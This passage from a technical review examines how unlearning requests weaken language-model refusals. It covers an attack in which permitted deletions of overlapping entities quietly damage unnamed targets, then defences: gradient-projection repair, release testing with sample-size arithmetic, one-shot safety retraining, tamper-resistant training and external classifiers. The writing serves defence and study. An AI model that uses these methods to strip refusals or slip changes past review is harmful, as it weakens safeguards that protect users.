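| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 7.0 | 12.3 |

Cybersecurity recovered completely in Mistral and about halfway in Qwen. Bias regained less than a third of its loss in either model. Across the six subjects meant to be retained, the average loss fell from 28.5 points to 10.5 in Mistral and from 31.7 to 19.8 in Qwen. MMLU scores changed by little more than a point.

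These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Mushtaq and colleagues tried three ratios of forgotten to retained examples and reported the best. The retained refusals also came from the subjects they tested, so the results don't show what happens to refusals on subjects left out of the retain set.

The same retained refusals worked better alongside harmful fine-tuning than alongside NPO. Mistral then refused slightly more often on the other subjects than it originally had, and Qwen's average refusal loss fell to 8.6 points. This is probably because fine-tuning trains the model toward particular answers on safety prompts, whereas NPO lowers the probability of the same opening words that the retain set makes more likely.

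Mushtaq and colleagues wanted to remove the safety refusals. A provider that wants to keep all its refusals would put every subject into the retain set, including the one a bad request targets. The two parts of the loss would then directly conflict, and nobody seems to have tested which would have more effect. The provider should also take the retained refusals from the model as it was before any unlearning. If it collects new ones from the current model each time, it will get few on any subject where the model has already stopped refusing.

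### Damage to things the request never named

A retain set is harder to choose when unlearning damages something unexpected. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li and colleagues demonstrated this with an attacker who wants a model to forget something the attacker is not allowed to have deleted. The attacker instead requests the deletion of permitted entities that overlap with the target inside the model.

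The experiments tested a Llama and a Qwen model on general facts, medical terms and demographic groups, using two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO). A judge model scored answers about each entity from 0 to 1. No unlearning request named the target entities, but their scores still fell by 0.331 on average, compared with 0.082 for unrelated entities. Random requests of the same size lowered the targets' scores by only 0.052.

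The largest drop was on demographic groups, where Llama's score fell from 0.850 to 0.281. Many of the wrong answers were fluent. One changed model described a child as an open-source web framework and Australia as a 2008 science fiction film.

A reviewer reading the requests would have little chance of predicting the effect on the unnamed targets, since the names of the paired entities shared almost no letters and were only moderately similar in meaning. Gentler unlearning doesn't solve the problem, because it also weakens the requested forgetting. When Li and colleagues increased the number of passes over the forget set from one to eight, the drop grew from 0.066 to 0.855 for the unnamed targets and from 0.033 to 0.800 for the requested entities.

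### Repairing the damage without undoing the request

Their defence leaves the unlearning algorithm alone and adds a check before it and a repair after it.

1. The provider lists the entities it wants to protect.
2. When a request arrives, it puts the same questions about every requested and protected entity to the model and records the activations at the entity's name. It rescales them so that directions common to all entities don't dominate, then compares them layer by layer. A cosine similarity of 0.9 or more in any layer marks the protected entity as at risk.
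3. It runs the unlearning algorithm as usual.
4. It trains the changed model to answer correctly about the entities at risk. The same training preserves unrelated knowledge, keeps the requested entities suppressed through gradient ascent, and pushes the overlapping representations apart.

Restoring a protected entity can also restore a requested one, so the repair removes the part of each update that would do so. Let g_P be the gradient of the loss on the protected entities and g_F the gradient of the loss on the requested ones. The repair replaces g_P with

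g_P − max(0, g_P · g_F / |g_F|²) × g_F

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the formula leaves g_P unchanged. Otherwise, it makes g_P perpendicular to g_F. For example, if g_P = (3, 4) and g_F = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). A small step along the result still helps the protected entity but, to a first approximation, has no effect on the requested one.

These are average scores over the three kinds of knowledge and both algorithms:

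| Model and entities | Original | After unlearning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, protected | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Llama, requested | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Llama, unrelated | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, protected | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Qwen, requested | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Qwen, unrelated | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

In Llama, the repair recovered about 85% of what the protected entities had lost, but it also brought back about 39% of what the model was supposed to forget. In the worst case, general facts under NPO, scores for the entities to be forgotten had fallen from 0.830 to 0.294 and rose back to 0.585 after the repair. A provider with a legal duty to delete that information would have to make the model forget it again. The repair brought back less of the forgotten information in Qwen, though that model had forgotten less to begin with.

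The check before unlearning was also tested on an easy case. The attacker chose its targets with the same overlap measure that the provider used to find them, so the provider was bound to flag them.

Li and colleagues tested their defence on facts rather than refusals, so it is a conjecture that it would also protect refusals. One of their examples hints that it might. When asked to describe Nintendo as a medical technology company, the original model declined, the damaged model complied, and the repaired model again said that Nintendo was not one.

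To adapt the method, a provider could put refusals on the protected list and compare activations at the end of each harmful prompt. The adapted method would work best for honest requests. If the request itself consisted of refusals, the repair would keep those refusals suppressed, as designed. The projection would also leave little of the repair's progress, since it keeps a share 1 − c², where c is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. At c = 0.9, that share is 19%.

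### Testing every model before release

A provider can use a release test without predicting which behaviors unlearning will damage. The provider runs a fixed set of prompts on the model before and after each unlearning job. If the results worsen by more than a preset threshold, the provider keeps the old weights in service.

The test battery should contain harmful requests on many subjects, because an unlearning request about one subject can damage refusals on another. It should also contain harmless requests that sound risky, since a repaired model may refuse too much. A person or a second classifier should check flagged replies for gibberish. The provider should run the test without the model's usual filters, which can hide a loss of refusals. It should also keep the test prompts out of its retain set, or good results may apply only to those prompts.

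Testing needs to compare each new model with the last one that went through full safety training, as well as with its immediate predecessor, to catch harm that builds up over several requests. Song and colleagues found that harm tended to grow over successive requests of 30 refusals each. If seven requests each raised the harmfulness score by two points, every new model could pass a test with a three-point limit on increases over its predecessor, but the final model would be 14 points worse than the original.

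Rolling back the model is simple before release but awkward afterward, because it also restores whatever the provider had lawfully deleted. An output filter can block that material while the provider looks for the cause. If a single request makes a batch of 64 fail the test, the provider can find it in about six rounds by unlearning half the batch, testing again, and repeating the process on whichever half contains the problem. This won't work if the damage comes from many requests that are each harmless alone.

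### How many prompts does the test need?

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of harmful requests and the provider wants to notice a rise to 10%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of catching the rise. Those choices correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors. If the provider uses separate random prompts before and after, the number it needs each time is about

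n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 340

With 340 prompts, 17 unsafe answers before unlearning and 28 or more afterward would set off the alarm.

Using the same prompts both times reduces the number needed, because only the prompts whose result changes count. If 6% of prompts go from safe to unsafe and 1% go the other way, about 170 prompts are enough. A few dozen would reveal a large loss, such as the rise in the average LLaMA score from 7.3 to 50.8 in Song and colleagues' main experiment. With 300 prompts, even the smaller rise in GPT-4o, from 7.7 to 17.0, would show up more than 95% of the time.

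Testing each subject separately takes many more prompts. With ten subjects and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Cutting the rate to 0.5% per subject lowers that chance to about 5%, but each subject then needs about 640 separate prompts, or 6,400 in all. HEx-PHI has only 30 prompts per category, so it can detect a collapse in refusals on one subject but not a modest decline.

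False alarms also waste time. A provider that runs one job a week at a 5% false-alarm rate would hold back two or three good models a year. It could rerun the test with new prompts before rejecting a model.

### Repeating safety training

A provider can also restore refusals after unlearning. Song and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because full safety training takes too much computing to repeat often, while requests to unlearn private or harmful data are urgent. Everyone would use the weakened model until the next round of training. If people send 10,000 harmful requests a day (an invented number) and the share that get harmful answers rises from 7% to 50%, a three-day wait produces 12,900 more harmful answers. *TRACE* also describes repeating full safety training for every customised model as computationally prohibitive.

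More recent work suggests that a much shorter repair can restore refusals. One reason, illustrated by the toy model, is that safety training makes its largest updates when a refusal is unlikely. After five steps of gradient ascent had cut the probability of refusing to 0.001%, one step of safety training raised it to 20% and a second raised it to 99.5%.

Real models can recover almost as quickly from harmful fine-tuning. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired damaged models by training them on a single refusal demonstration. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

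| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

The repair took about a minute of GPU time on an older Llama model and hardly changed its scores on general benchmarks. Mistral and Qwen became slightly safer but still answered many harmful requests.

The choice of example matters. For that older Llama, almost no harmful requests succeeded when the example was a general refusal, compared with 16.4% when it was a refusal about malware. Zhang and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to pick the example from 256 candidates. They explain the result by the similarity of refusal gradients, since a single general refusal pushed the weights in nearly the same directions as the whole set.

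*When Safety Routing Breaks* reports similar results for fine-tuning on harmless data. Ten safety examples reversed the damage from 100 ordinary examples, and 50 reversed the damage from 5,000. Without further training, starting each reply with a refusal phrase cut one model's rate of harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.12% and another's from 85.7% to 34.85%. The models could evidently still refuse once a reply had begun that way. The experiments were in English and covered two model families, at 7 and 8 billion parameters. One repaired model lost 10.6 points on a reading test.

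*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) concludes that renewed safety training only partly undoes deliberate damage, often makes the model slightly less useful, and can make a model that already had robust safeguards less safe. *Q-realign* (2026) builds safety repair into quantization, the step that compresses a model's weights for deployment, and restored a 7-billion-parameter model within 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

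All of these studies repaired fine-tuned models, so their results may overstate how well repair works after refusal forgetting. Harmless fine-tuning leaves much of the refusal mechanism in place, while refusal forgetting targets it directly. A provider could easily test whether the mechanism remains by starting an unlearned model's replies with "I'm sorry" and seeing whether it goes on to refuse.

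If a short repair works, the provider can largely avoid the exposed interval that worries Song and colleagues by unlearning, repairing and testing the model before anyone uses it. The extra work takes hours, and the legal deadline is a month. After the repair, the provider should check that the requested material is still gone, because much of the unlearned material came back in Li and colleagues' experiments.

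### Training weights to resist tampering

A developer can also try to make refusals harder to remove, rather than repairing them afterwards. In *AntiDote* (2026), Sanyal, Ray and Mandal train a model against a second network that acts as the attacker. The attacker takes the model's activations as input and produces a small change to the model's weights that favours harmful answers over safe ones. The model then learns to prefer the safe answer with that change in place. The two networks train in turns, while separate training on the unattacked model preserves its general ability.

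They then fine-tuned ten models on data that was 20% harmful. With the new method, Llama-3.2-3B, the size and generation that Song and colleagues used, gave unsafe answers to 5.3% of test requests, compared with 33.7% after standard training. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 9.8% and 44.2%. Booster, an earlier method, came fairly close, with 8.3% for Llama and 13.5% for Gemma, and did slightly better than the new method on one of the ten models.

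*TamperBench* (2026) independently tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences of this type largely failed. Developers usually choose the attacks used to test their own defences, which partly explains why their results differ from independent ones.

A forget request is a weaker attack than most of these because the requester can't choose the algorithm or its settings, or retry repeatedly in private. A defence that fails for open weights might therefore still help a provider. Sanyal and colleagues didn't test unlearning requests, but their simulated attacker makes safe answers less likely relative to harmful ones, which resembles making a model forget refusals. It isn't clear whether weights that resist harmful changes would make legitimate unlearning harder.

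### Classifiers outside the model

Separate classifiers can check what users ask and what the model replies. They have their own weights, so unlearning applied to the model doesn't change them.

Safety classifiers also now need much less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system whose second stage is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system adds about one fortieth as much computation as the single large classifier in the same paper. It refused 0.05% of real traffic. Attackers found no universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that gets answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

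Eight questions can't show how well such a system covers fraud, harassment and everything else models normally refuse. To protect every subject equally, a provider would need more classifiers or broader ones, and would probably turn away more honest users. Song and colleagues also point to earlier studies where carefully written prompts got past external safeguards. Their own GPT-4o copy became more harmful even with OpenAI's checks running.

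The number of harmful answers that reach users also depends on the model behind the classifier. Suppose a classifier misses one harmful answer in 20, whichever model wrote it. If the model answers 7% of harmful requests, 0.35% of all such requests lead to a harmful answer that reaches the user. If the model has lost its refusals and answers 60%, that share rises to 3%, almost nine times as high.
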